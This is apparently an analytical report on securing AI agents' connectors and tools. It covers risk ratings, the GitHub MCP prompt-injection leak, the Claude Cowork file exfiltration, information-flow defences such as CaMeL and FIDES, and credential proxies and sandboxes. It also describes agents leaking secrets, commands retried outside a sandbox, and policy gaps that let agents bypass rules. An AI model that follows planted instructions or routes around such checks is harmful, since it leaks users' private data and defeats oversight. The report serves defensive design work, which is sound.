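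OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* proposed a similar system in spring 2025. It advises developers to rate every tool as low, medium or high risk, based on factors such as whether it reads or writes data, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs, and its financial impact. The software should then act on the rating, for example by pausing for an automated check or passing the decision to a person before running a high-risk tool. The guide recommends human oversight of high-risk actions, such as cancelling users' orders, authorising large refunds and making payments, until confidence in the agent has grown.

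This system is sensible, and it rates individual tools rather than whole services. For ranking connectors, however, its factors leave out who outside the organisation can see the result, and it underrates tools that read confidential material because it treats "read-only" as a sign of low risk. OpenAI also doesn't explain how to weigh the factors against each other, so two developers could reasonably give the same tool different ratings.

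A developer also has to make sure the check finishes before the agent acts. OpenAI's software kit for agents includes guardrails, which are automated checks on an agent's input and output. By default, the kit runs them alongside the agent and interrupts it if one finds a problem. This saves time when the agent is only composing an answer, but when it is sending an email, the interruption might come after the message has gone.

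The guide also recommends adding tools to an agent incrementally, but its stated reasons are to keep complexity manageable and to make the agent easier to evaluate and maintain. A developer who adds tools for those reasons need not start with the least dangerous one, which may help explain why the order of connectors in real products follows risk only loosely.

### A worked example

A rough calculation can show which of these factors drives a ranking:

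> expected loss = calls × chance that a call is harmful × damage per harmful call × share of the damage that cannot be undone

The numbers below are invented and describe one month at an imaginary company whose agents can also send text out, for example through a web tool.

| Operation | Calls | Chance of harm | Damage | Share that cannot be undone | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exporting a file | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $200 | 10% | $20 |
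| Opening a pull request | 500 | 1 in 100 | $1,000 | 5% | $250 |
| Sending an email | 500 | 1 in 500 | $2,000 | 100% | $2,000 |
| Reading a private repository | 5,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $50,000 | 100% | $2,500 |

Five pull requests go wrong each month, far more than any other action in the table, but they cost little because reviewers catch nearly all of them. Reading has the highest total expected loss, partly because the assumed damage is a leak of the company's code, which nobody can undo. The expected loss is only 50 cents per read, compared with $4 per email, but the agents read ten times as often as they send.

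The ranking is fragile. If the chance of harm from reading were half as large, email would be at the top. If the repository were public, leaking its code would cause no loss and reading would drop to the bottom. If the company let the agent merge pull requests without review, and the share of damage that cannot be undone rose from 5% to 60%, their expected loss would be $3,000 a month, the highest in the table. The service, the agent and its error rate would be unchanged, so the original figure was low because of the review, not because of GitHub.

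An average also hides how losses are spread over time. The pull requests cost this company about $50 five times a month, while reading costs nothing in most months and $50,000 about once every 20 months. Even if the averages were equal, a small company might easily survive the first pattern but not the second, which is a reason to look at severity separately. The chance of harm from a tool can also change. An attacker who learns that an agent reads a certain repository has a reason to plant instructions there, and one successful instruction could affect many calls at once.

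Real companies rarely know these probabilities, especially for a connector they have not used yet. The calculation is more useful for finding which assumption matters most than for producing a budget figure.

### "GitHub" covers too many operations

Three operations on the same repository show why a single risk rating for GitHub would mean little.

Reading an issue doesn't change anything, but an issue in a public repository may contain instructions from a stranger. The risk comes from what the agent can do after reading them.

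Pushing directly to the main branch bypasses the protection of a pull request. Many companies automatically publish whatever reaches that branch, so a faulty push could take down a shop's checkout page within minutes. Git can restore the old code, but the shop would still have lost customers while the page was down.

A one-line change to a build script can alter what runs when the company tests or packages its software, often on a machine with access to passwords and signing keys. GitHub has a separate permission for editing workflow files, which define its automated jobs, and OpenAI's setup instructions list that permission apart from the one for ordinary contents. This protection is only partial, because a workflow file often just starts a script stored elsewhere in the repository, and an agent with ordinary write access can edit that script.

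Two tools that each look harmless can be risky together. GitHub's guide suggests asking an agent to list critical Dependabot alerts across all of a user's repositories and create an issue for each. Dependabot is GitHub's service for warning maintainers about known flaws in the software their project uses. In a public repository, the new issue would disclose a weakness that the team has not yet fixed, even with no attacker involved and both tools working as designed. Anyone ranking the risk of `create_issue` therefore has to consider what else the agent has read.

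### Limiting a connector to certain operations

Some products let developers apply a ranking of this kind directly. Mistral AI's *Connect the dots* (2026), published on 22 May 2026, introduced settings that control which of a connector's tools an agent can use. Its example gives an agent the GitHub connector without the tool for deleting files:

```
{"type": "connector", "connector_id": "github",
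 "tool_configuration": {"exclude": ["delete_file"]}}
```

The agent in the example checks whether open-source software is safe to adopt, which only requires reading. Excluding only the file deletion tool leaves the agent with any other write tools the connector has. Deletion is also an odd choice for the one tool to exclude, since Git makes deleted files easy to recover. An agent might also achieve much the same effect by using a file update tool to replace a file's contents with nothing.

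An `include` list fits this job better because it permits only the tools it names. Mistral's Gmail example permits only searching and adds `requires_confirmation`, which makes the program wait for a decision before each search. If the service's developer adds a tool next month, an `exclude` list will presumably let the agent use it, while an `include` list won't. This matters especially for remote connectors because, as Anthropic points out, they can change at any point after a customer has approved them.

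Filtering by tool name works only if each tool does one kind of thing, and GitHub has been moving away from that design. GitHub (2025) merged six tools for reading pull requests into one called `pull_request_read`, in which an argument named `method` selects the operation. This doesn't weaken a filter much, because all six only read. But `label_write` uses the same kind of argument to choose between creating, updating and deleting a label, so a developer can't use tool names to let an agent create labels but not delete them.

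A gateway could make the distinction by reading the `method` argument in the body of the call, but the `Mcp-Name` header would show only `label_write`. GitHub had a practical reason to combine tools, since every tool description takes up space in the model's context. GitHub (2026) reported saving around 23,000 tokens (units of text that a model processes, not credentials), or half, in a release that also consolidated its project-management tools. Having fewer tools probably also makes it easier for a model to choose between them, but each combined tool needs a more careful rule.

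An earlier version of GitHub's server let users turn off whole groups of tools, but every group was on by default. GitHub recommended enabling only the groups users needed, mainly to help the model choose the right tool and to save space in its context window. Users who kept the defaults relied on their access token to limit what the agent could do.

With GitHub's January 2026 release, the server began checking what a user's classic personal access token, an older type of credential, permitted and hiding the tools it did not cover. This saves the agent from attempting calls that would fail. It doesn't make a powerful token safer, because a script that obtains the token can bypass the server. With a read-only token, GitHub would refuse to delete a label whether or not the request went through the server.

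## Attacks and leaks through code-hosting connectors, from May 2025

A user who connects an agent to GitHub with a token for their whole account gives it access to their private repositories as well as their public ones. *GitHub MCP Exploited*, published on 26 May 2025 by Invariant Labs, a company that sells security tools for agents, showed how a stranger could exploit that access without breaking into anything.

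### Public text in, private data out

The user in this case asked an agent to review the open issues in a public repository, where anyone with a GitHub account can file one. An attacker had filed an issue containing instructions, which entered the model's context. The agent then read data from the user's private repositories and put it in a pull request to the public one, where anyone could read it.

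Invariant Labs staged this attack with demonstration repositories and Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model. The pull request exposed the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America, and their salary. The company described one successful run and gave no success rate, so the case shows that the attack could work but not how often. Later models resist such instructions better.

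According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the attack did not exploit a bug in the server, which had access to the private repositories because it worked with the user's account. Claude Desktop, the program running the agent, asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs observed that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

The case also shows a gap in the argument for code hosting. Closing a pull request discards a bad code change, but any private data in the request leaks as soon as the request is opened.

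Invariant Labs proposed that a wrapper between the agent and the server limit the agent to one repository per session. The wrapper compares the owner and repository in each call with those in earlier calls and refuses the call if they differ. This would have stopped the demonstrated attack when the agent tried to read a private repository, without the wrapper having to analyze any text.

The rule would also block a lot of legitimate work, such as fixing a bug that involves both a website and a library it uses, even if both repositories are public. And it would miss some leaks. An agent could copy a Dependabot alert into a public issue in the same repository, or use an email connector to send out the contents of a private repository without naming a second one.

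### A leak without an attacker

Adam, Lu and colleagues at Brown University (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, describe a leak that needs no attacker. A developer asks an agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an old one, and later asks it to publish the project on GitHub. The file, `.env`, contains a secret key for an outside service. The agent copies the file with one tool and runs Git commands with another, and the key ends up on GitHub. The researchers saw this happen with Claude 4.5 Haiku, although they had made the agent aware of what the file contained.

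The developer had asked for both actions, and both are routine. If the file had contained only a setting for error messages, publishing it would have been fine. So a permanent rule for either tool would be wrong in one of the two situations.

The researchers' remedy starts with a program that analyzes the tools' code in advance and lists the effects the code could have, such as writing files or sending network traffic. This list, which they call a synopsis, includes effects that the tool's description leaves out. But it can't show which file a tool will write to, because that depends on the call. So the tool's developer also wraps each of these operations in its own small sandbox, which receives its limits with each call. The analysis program checks that the developer hasn't missed any operations.

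Before each call, a policy engine on the user's side compares the synopsis with the user's policy, then refuses the call or sends it on with limits for the sandboxes. When the developer asks to publish the project, the engine could block all network traffic, or hide the `.env` file and let Git publish the rest. Hiding the file would presumably work only if the agent had not yet committed it, because Git publishes what is in its history.

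Adam and colleagues built a prototype for tools written in the programming language Rust and replayed recorded sessions from three situations: the leaked key, the agent saving a file in the wrong place, and a tool secretly reporting usage figures to an outside server while a developer worked on confidential code. Each situation had a harmless version that the system should allow and a harmful one that it should block.

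| Protection | Harmless versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around all the tools | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis and a sandbox for each operation | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The fixed sandbox did badly because the right limits changed from one request to the next. The perfect score in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks, since the system's designers chose all six cases. They also assumed an "oracle" that supplied the right policy for each call, so the system didn't have to recognise that the key was secret, which seems to be the hardest part of the problem. The researchers suggest that a language model could write the policies, but it would sometimes get them wrong.

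The approach also requires tool developers to change their code. Many MCP servers use Python or JavaScript, where this kind of analysis is harder. If a tool runs on another company's machine, the user's software needs proof that the machine is running the analysed code.

### Adding up the labels

In both leaks, an agent combined operations that would have passed review individually. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) wrote that an attacker can steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. He noted that the GitHub server offered all three by itself.

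The test is easy to state formally. Give each tool the label P if it reads private data, U if it takes in text from people the user has no reason to trust, and S if it can send anything outward. A session then has every label that any of its tools has:

> labels(session) = labels(tool 1) ∪ labels(tool 2) ∪ …

The session fails the test if this set contains P, U and S. Two connectors can each pass the test and still fail it together:

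| Connected in one session | P: private data | U: untrusted text | S: sends outward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a private repository that only colleagues write to | Yes | No | No | Passes |
| Reading and answering issues in a public repository | No | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fails |

A company might approve these connectors months apart, for good reasons each time. The second approval would create the risk, even though neither connector had changed. A connector's "low-risk" rating is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what else the agent can use.

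The labels apply more widely than they may seem to. Even a read-only email connector has the label U, because strangers can write to the user. Willison points out that loading an image or showing a link for the user to click can be enough to send data out. Software vendors usually fix such leaks in their own products quickly, but Willison argues that vendors can't protect users who combine tools from different sources.

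Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, turned a similar test into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person approving its actions. The main difference from the trifecta is the addition of "change state", which includes deleting files and merging code. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed this addition because the trifecta covers only data theft.

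A developer could apply Meta's rule to the Invariant Labs case in several ways. The agent could read only issues written by people the user trusts, or it could work without access to private repositories. A person could also check each pull request before the agent opens it. These options have different drawbacks for the user, and Meta leaves the choice to the developer.

### Where the Rule of Two is too strict or too loose

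Labels describe what a tool could do, which may be much more than it does in a given session. Suppose an agent answers a public issue, then reads a private file and stops. The session has all three labels, but nothing has leaked because the agent sent its message before it read the file. Meta partly accounts for the order of actions by allowing an agent to start with web access and no private data, then permanently give up outside communication before it opens internal systems.

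The labels also don't depend on who receives a message. If an agent emails the user's manager a summary of a private project, that counts as external communication, even though the manager is allowed to read everything in it. Meta also concedes that the rule fits poorly with some uses people want, such as background jobs where stopping for approval would defeat the purpose.

In other cases the rule is too loose. Posting on Hacker News as simonw, Willison objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of untrusted input and changing state as "safe". Meta accepted the objection and changed the diagram. For example, an agent with no secrets to steal might read strangers' issues and have permission to merge code into a popular public repository. An attacker might get it to merge malicious code that reaches everyone who uses the software. A developer could also argue that such a repository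 is a "sensitive system", in which case the agent already has all three properties. The rule therefore depends quite a lot on how people interpret its terms.

Both tests would have allowed the Brown leak, because the agent read private data and sent it out but took in no untrusted text. Meta says the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes.

Another problem with counting by session is that, as Anthropic warns, agents increasingly keep memory and files from one session to the next. An instruction that an attacker plants in one session can therefore return in a later one that seems to contain no untrusted text. A careful implementation would have to keep the label U on anything the agent saved after reading untrusted text.

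### Inspecting what a connector brings in

As with the poisoned README, vetting a connector's code doesn't cover the text it delivers. Anthropic writes that "an audited connector isn't the same as audited data."

Anthropic therefore inspects data as it arrives. In Claude Code and Claude Cowork, tool calls go through proxies that can check a result before it enters the model's context, and a small, fast model can do the checking. Anthropic accepts that inspection adds delay and will miss some attacks, but prefers it to relying on logs afterwards.

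A company may not be able to rely heavily on recognising attacks. Willison describes *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by researchers including people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules). Attackers who could keep adjusting their attempts succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the attack success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero. The paper doesn't measure Anthropic's current classifiers, but it is a good reason to want a protection that works even when an attack isn't recognised.

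### CaMeL: recording where each value came from

Two systems from spring 2025 label the data itself, so a wrapper can refuse a dangerous combination without judging whether a text is malicious. One is Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes.

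1. A model that sees only the user's request writes a short program with the steps needed, in a restricted form of Python.
2. A separate model, which has no tools, reads the notes and extracts the address and the document's name.
3. A special interpreter runs the program and records which values came from which sources.
4. Before the program sends the document, the interpreter checks the address against a policy. Because the address came from the notes, which someone else may have edited, the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

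In 2023, Willison proposed separating the two models. This separation prevented text in the notes from adding new steps, but an attacker could still replace Bob's address with another. CaMeL's interpreter prevents this by tracing the address back to its source.

The guarantee depends on the software keeping every label. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates services such as Slack, email and banking. The attacks planted misleading data rather than instructions. In CaMeL's normal mode, 23.1% of them succeeded because the software lost the "untrusted" label when the separate model extracted a value from a tool's response. None succeeded in strict mode, which also tracks less direct kinds of influence. The design therefore held up better than the implementation, but the researchers caution that complete policies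 are much harder to write for real services.

With CaMeL, someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date, and users may tire of approval requests here too. CaMeL also can't easily handle a request such as "do whatever this file says", because the model writes its program before anyone has read the data. Parts of CaMeL may be unnecessary, however. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports that TACIT, a system that lets the agent work in an ordinary loop, completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL.

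### FIDES: who may read it, and who may have written it

The other system is FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft. It gives each piece of data a label for who may read it and another for whether its source is trusted. When the agent combines two pieces, the result gets the stricter label:

> readers(x combined with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

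If Ann, Ben and Cleo may read one file, and Ben, Cleo and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cleo may read a summary of both. Likewise, anything the agent produces from untrusted text is also untrusted.

FIDES can then enforce two policies just before a tool call. The first allows an agent to take a consequential action only if the decision was based solely on trusted data. The second allows it to send information only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

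The pull request in the Invariant Labs case would have broken both policies, because a stranger's issue had led to it and it would have shown private data to the public. The policy on readers could also have stopped the Brown leak, since it applies even when no attacker is involved. That would have worked only if someone had labeled the key file correctly and the label had survived the copying.

Applied strictly, these policies would make an agent almost useless after it read one untrusted message, because everything afterward would also count as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by replacing untrusted text in the main model's conversation with a variable name, such as `#read_emails_0`, which the model can pass to another tool without reading the text.

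If the agent needs to know something about the text, an isolated model can answer a question about it. FIDES can restrict that answer to yes or no, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. An attacker can still influence the answer but can't put new instructions in a single yes or no, so a policy may allow the agent to act on it. Anthropic warns of a related danger, that a system may treat text from its own sub-agents as more trustworthy than the raw material behind it.

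Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o model, though without the restricted answers. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES. An ordinary agent with the same policy checks also stopped every attack, so the security comes from the checks. What FIDES adds is a way to complete more tasks under them, as their results without attacks show:

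| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

In three of the four areas, FIDES regained much of the task completion lost to the checks. It still completed only about half as many Slack tasks as the unprotected agent, a serious drawback for a company that bought the agent to save time. In travel, it did worse than the ordinary agent with checks because the policies already allowed most of the travel tools and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables.

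A better model can reduce some of these losses. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised FIDES's completion rate in travel from 41% to 68%, and current models would probably do even better. Other losses will remain because the system is working as intended. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also how a prompt injection works.

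The researchers also had an easier labeling task than a company would. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, and a company has no such list of attacks for its own data. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, adds that this kind of tracking slows agents down substantially, and calls for principled ways to relax labels when that is safe.

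### Filtering by author on GitHub

GitHub has adopted a simpler form of labelling, based on who wrote a text. Its MCP server has an optional lockdown mode for public repositories, which withholds the text of an issue or comment unless its author has permission to push code to the repository. This mode would have kept the agent in the Invariant Labs case from seeing the stranger's issue. Invariant Labs' argument that GitHub could not solve the problem alone by changing the server therefore now looks somewhat too pessimistic for this route of attack.

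How much lockdown mode limits an agent depends on who writes the project's issues. If 80 of 100 open issues come from people who can't push code, the agent can work on only the other 20. Many open-source projects want help with issues mainly because of reports from strangers. The filter can also miss untrusted text when a trusted author passes it on, such as by pasting a customer's email into an issue.

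GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents as automated jobs in a repository, assigns integrity levels to content based on the author's relationship to the project and whether the project has accepted the contribution. For example, merged code ranks above a newcomer's comment. The person who sets up a job chooses the lowest level its agent may read.

A job that writes release notes can read only merged work and lose almost nothing, but one that sorts new bug reports has to accept text at the lowest trust level, because strangers write most of the reports. Whoever sets up the bug-sorting job can compensate by blocking its access to private repositories and allowing it only to add labels to issues.

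## Sandboxes and proxies that hold the credentials, from October 2025

An agent that reads only trusted text still works with a token that may give access to every repository in the user's account. In October 2025, Anthropic released two features that limited what an agent could do with such access. One set fixed limits on the commands Claude Code runs on a user's computer. The other ran Claude Code in the cloud and kept the user's GitHub token off the machine where the agent worked. Other companies described or released similar systems over the following year.

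### From permission prompts to fixed limits

Anthropic had earlier reported that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably for routine commands. So Anthropic also tested attention directly. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with those of the classifier that approves commands in Claude Code's auto mode. The published totals work out as follows:

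| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89%. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. They had no project of their own to protect, so developers at work may do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default.

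The alternative to asking for permission is to limit what a command can do, so that most commands can safely run without a prompt. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) announced a sandbox that uses the operating system's own controls, and reported that it had cut permission prompts by 84%. Both the 93% and the 84% are the company's own figures. The 84% comes from use inside Anthropic and doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

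Inside this sandbox, a command can change files only in the project's folder and a few other places. It can reach the network only through a local socket to a proxy outside the sandbox, which allows connections to approved domains. The same limits apply to any program the command starts. Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs both kinds of limit. A hijacked agent could send out the user's keys if it had unrestricted network access. If only its network access were limited, it could alter a program that later runs outside the sandbox and regain access that way.

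Anthropic's sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands. Local MCP servers and Claude's own tools for reading and editing files run outside it, so a rule that hides a file from shell commands doesn't hide it from Claude's file reader. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs the commands without it. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. A standing permission for `curl`, a common download program, also lets Claude retry it there without a prompt. Users and administrators can turn off both fallbacks. Until they do, the sandbox fails Anderson's test, which requires that the check always run.

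Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user has chosen another default. So for many people who run Claude Code on their own computers, a model now decides which actions to allow, where they used to be asked for permission, and they have to turn on the sandbox if they want its fixed limits.

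### A push from Claude Code on the web

Anthropic has more control in the cloud, where it runs the machine. Claude Code on the web, released on 20 October 2025, gives each session its own sandbox on Anthropic's infrastructure. Suppose the agent has repaired the broken login button and wants to push its branch to GitHub. At launch, the process worked like this:

1. The agent runs `git push`. The Git program in the sandbox has a limited credential, which it presents to Anthropic's proxy.
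2. The proxy, which runs outside the sandbox, verifies this credential.
3. The proxy inspects the push. A push begins with a list of the branches it will change, so the proxy can check that the agent is pushing only to the branch configured for the session.
4. The proxy attaches the user's real GitHub token and forwards the request.
5. GitHub checks the token and updates the branch.

Malicious code in the sandbox could steal the limited credential, but the thief presumably couldn't use it at GitHub, because it works only with the proxy.

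Anthropic has since relaxed the branch check in step 3. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* still described pushes as restricted to the session's current branch. By late 2026, Anthropic's proxy rejected tags and branch deletions but no longer limited which branches a push could update, and the company referred customers to GitHub's branch protection to set that limit. A customer who relied on the launch description and never set up branch protection could now have an agent that pushes directly to the main branch. The real token is still as well hidden as before, but hiding a token doesn't by itself limit how it is used.

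The proxy does still limit GitHub API requests to the repositories attached to the session, and refuses the rest with an error. This would have kept the agent in the Invariant Labs case from reading the user's private repositories, unless the user had attached those too.

Scripts often read a GitHub token from an environment variable, a named setting that any program in the session can access. In the sandbox, this variable contains the placeholder text `proxy-injected`, and the proxy substitutes the real credential when a request goes out. Users can undo this protection by setting their own token, which enters the sandbox unchanged.

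During 2026 Anthropic extended the method beyond GitHub. In July it had no secure store for other keys in cloud environments and advised users not to put credentials there. It later added "network secrets", keys that a proxy attaches to requests for particular hosts after the requests leave the virtual machine. Storing a secret also lets the environment connect to those hosts, even if its settings would otherwise block them. The secret then applies to every session in that environment, whoever started it.

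### Credential brokers at OpenAI and Cloudflare

OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends a similar arrangement, which it calls a credential broker. The broker sits outside the agent's environment and adds secrets to approved requests. OpenAI warns that keeping a key in a secrets manager is not enough if the company copies it into the environment when work begins, because code the agent writes can read it there.

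OpenAI's "executor", which connects the customer's environment to OpenAI's service, still needs one key inside that environment, where the agent's code can read it. OpenAI limits the possible damage by restricting this key to connecting environments. The customer's main API key stays outside.

OpenAI leaves the customer to set up the broker. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026), published on 13 April, describes how to write one in a few lines of JavaScript. The developer writes a function for each host, and Cloudflare passes every request for that host through the function, which can log, change or refuse it. The function can also look up which sandbox sent the request and add a different key for each sandbox.

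Cloudflare considered two common alternatives to a proxy. An ordinary token is simple, but the developer has to trust the sandbox not to leak it. A short-lived identity token, which the agent exchanges for brief access to a service, is safer, but many services don't support it. A proxy works with any service that accepts a key in a web request, and it can enforce limits that the service itself doesn't offer.

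An invented function in Cloudflare's style could let an agent read from GitHub and open issues in one repository:

```js
static outboundByHost = {
  "api.github.com": (request, env) => {
    const path = new URL(request.url).pathname;
    const opensIssue = request.method === "POST"
      && path === "/repos/acme/website/issues";
    if (request.method !== "GET" && !opensIssue) {
      return new Response("Not allowed", { status: 403 });
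    }
    const headers = new Headers(request.headers);
    headers.set("Authorization", `Bearer ${env.GITHUB_TOKEN}`);
    return fetch(request, { headers });
  }
};
```

The agent never sees the token, and it can only write issues in `acme/website`. But the function attaches the token to every GET request, so the agent can read any private repository that the token covers. If `acme/website` is public, the agent can paste what it read into an issue there. This code would therefore allow the Invariant Labs leak, but through an issue instead of a pull request.

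The easiest fix is a token with narrower permissions. Schmid's *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* describes the same kind of injection for agents that use Google's Gemini models, and recommends a token restricted to the repositories the agent needs. GitHub then rejects the request to read the private repository even if the proxy lets it through.

Cloudflare's rules can also change during a task. In one of its examples, a sandbox copies a repository from GitHub and installs packages, then loses web access before the agent starts work. The session can therefore no longer send data out by the time it handles private material, which is similar to the order Meta allows under its Rule of Two. This suits tasks that need outside services only at the start. An agent that has to open a pull request at the end would need the connection back.

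### A refused write in OpenShell

NVIDIA's OpenShell, which the company describes as an early preview, runs agents in sandboxes. Its proxy checks which program is making a request and the request's destination, method and path. The default policy lets agents read from GitHub but not write to it.

NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* works through an example. A developer asks Claude Code, running in the sandbox, to write a short script and push it to a repository. Claude tries to create the file through GitHub's programming interface with a PUT request, the kind that stores something at a given address. The proxy refuses it and records the refusal. With some fields left out and an invented repository, the entry looks like this:

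```
l7_action:   PUT
l7_target:   /repos/acme/website/contents/hello_world.py
l7_decision: deny
dst_host:    api.github.com
policy:      github_rest_api
```

The token has permission for this write, but the request never reaches GitHub. The developer copies the reason for the refusal into a second coding agent outside the sandbox and asks it to draft a policy that allows pushes to this one repository. The developer checks the draft against NVIDIA's reference version and applies it. The sandbox loads the new rules without a restart, and the next push succeeds.

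Copying the reason across is risky because, in the tutorial, it comes from the sandboxed agent's reply. If that agent has read an attacker's instructions, its reply could carry them to an agent that runs outside the sandbox on the developer's machine. Copying from the log would be safer because the proxy writes it, although the sandboxed agent still chooses the path that appears there.

The tutorial also has the developer paste the GitHub token into the conversation, so the agent holds the real credential and only the network rules limit how it can use it. Those rules are enough while the token stays in the sandbox, but anyone who obtained it could use it elsewhere. NVIDIA now also supports placeholders, which OpenShell replaces with real credentials only for authorised destinations.

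### Why the HTTP method isn't enough

For the refused PUT, the method was a good guide. On GitHub's ordinary interface, GET requests read, while PUT and DELETE requests change something. Git traffic doesn't follow this pattern, because the main request is a POST whether the agent is downloading code or pushing it:

```
POST /acme/website.git/git-upload-pack     (download)
POST /acme/website.git/git-receive-pack    (push)
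```

The names describe the server's side, so the server uploads when the agent downloads. A wrapper can tell the two apart by their paths.

GitHub's GraphQL interface is harder to police. It lets a program specify exactly what data it wants, and it takes ordinary reads and writes alike as POST requests to a single address:

```
POST /graphql
{"query": "query { viewer { login } }"}

POST /graphql
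{"query": "mutation { deleteRef(input: {refId: \"...\"}) { clientMutationId } }"}
```

The first request fetches the user's account name, and the second deletes a branch. Both use POST, and both have a JSON field called `query`. A proxy that filters only by HTTP method would have to either block the harmless read or allow the deletion.

Anthropic's GitHub proxy avoids the problem by refusing all GraphQL requests. This rule is easy to enforce, but it breaks the `gh pr` and `gh issue` commands in GitHub's command-line program and blocks features that exist only in GraphQL, such as GitHub's current project boards. Claude can use the ordinary interface for most other work.

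OpenShell reads the body of the request instead. Its reference policy allows all GraphQL queries and three kinds of write: creating an issue, updating an issue, and adding a comment. It explicitly blocks requests to delete repositories or branches, or to change branch protection.

That policy has gaps, at least as NVIDIA printed it. It permits every method on the ordinary interface for the chosen repository, so an agent could use that interface to delete branches or change branch protection, which the policy forbids through GraphQL. The GraphQL rules also don't name a repository, so a query could read any repository that the token covers, which in the tutorial can include all of the developer's private ones. The agent could then post the contents in a public issue. An entry for package installers also lets Python programs connect to `api.github.com` with no methods or paths specified, which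 looks like another way around the rules.

NVIDIA presents this policy as access "scoped to a single repository", and most of its GitHub rules name the repository. A developer who approved the policy after checking for the repository's name would probably miss all of these gaps.

### Agents that draft their own permissions

NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes an OpenShell feature, off by default, that lets the sandboxed agent draft policy changes. When the proxy refuses a request, the error message includes the host, method and path, and points to instructions for proposing a rule. The agent might, for example, ask for permission to send PUT requests to files under `docs/` in one repository. A developer reviews the proposal from outside the sandbox. If the developer rejects it, OpenShell passes the reason back to the agent, which can submit a narrower version.

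A good argument for this is that the agent has the exact details of the failed request, so it can ask for one method on one path, whereas a developer in a hurry might allow the whole domain to make the error go away.

A hijacked agent can also submit proposals with plausible explanations, so NVIDIA tells developers to base their decision on the structured rule and treat the agent's explanation as background. The agent can't propose GraphQL rules this way, and approving a proposal doesn't open addresses on the company's internal network. These restrictions help, but the developer still has to be able to work out what a rule allows.

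A bad approval also matters more here than at an ordinary permission prompt, where it lets one dangerous command run once. An approved rule lets through every matching request while it remains in force, including requests an attacker thinks of later.

People may read these policy proposals more carefully than individual permission requests. In Anthropic's data, users rejected 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans give people more to disagree about, so attention doesn't explain the whole gap, and an agent that submitted dozens of policy proposals a day would probably wear its reviewer down too. It helps to compare the proposed rule with the failed request and question anything extra. In NVIDIA's tutorial, the failed request would have created one file, while the reference policy permits every method across the whole repository.

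### An allowed domain that let files out

The Claude Cowork leak, in which files were sent out through an allowed domain, became public in January 2026. According to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*, the security company PromptArmor documented it two days after Cowork's preview release, and the underlying weakness was publicly known before Cowork existed. Willison (2026) wrote about the leak on 14 January in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*.

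Cowork kept the user's credentials outside the virtual machine, but that didn't help because the attacker had supplied a different key. To protect data, a wrapper therefore has to control which credentials go out as well as which ones the agent can see.

Anthropic's fix checks for the session's own token. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something for the sender, because that fetch would start outside the virtual machine and bypass the proxy.

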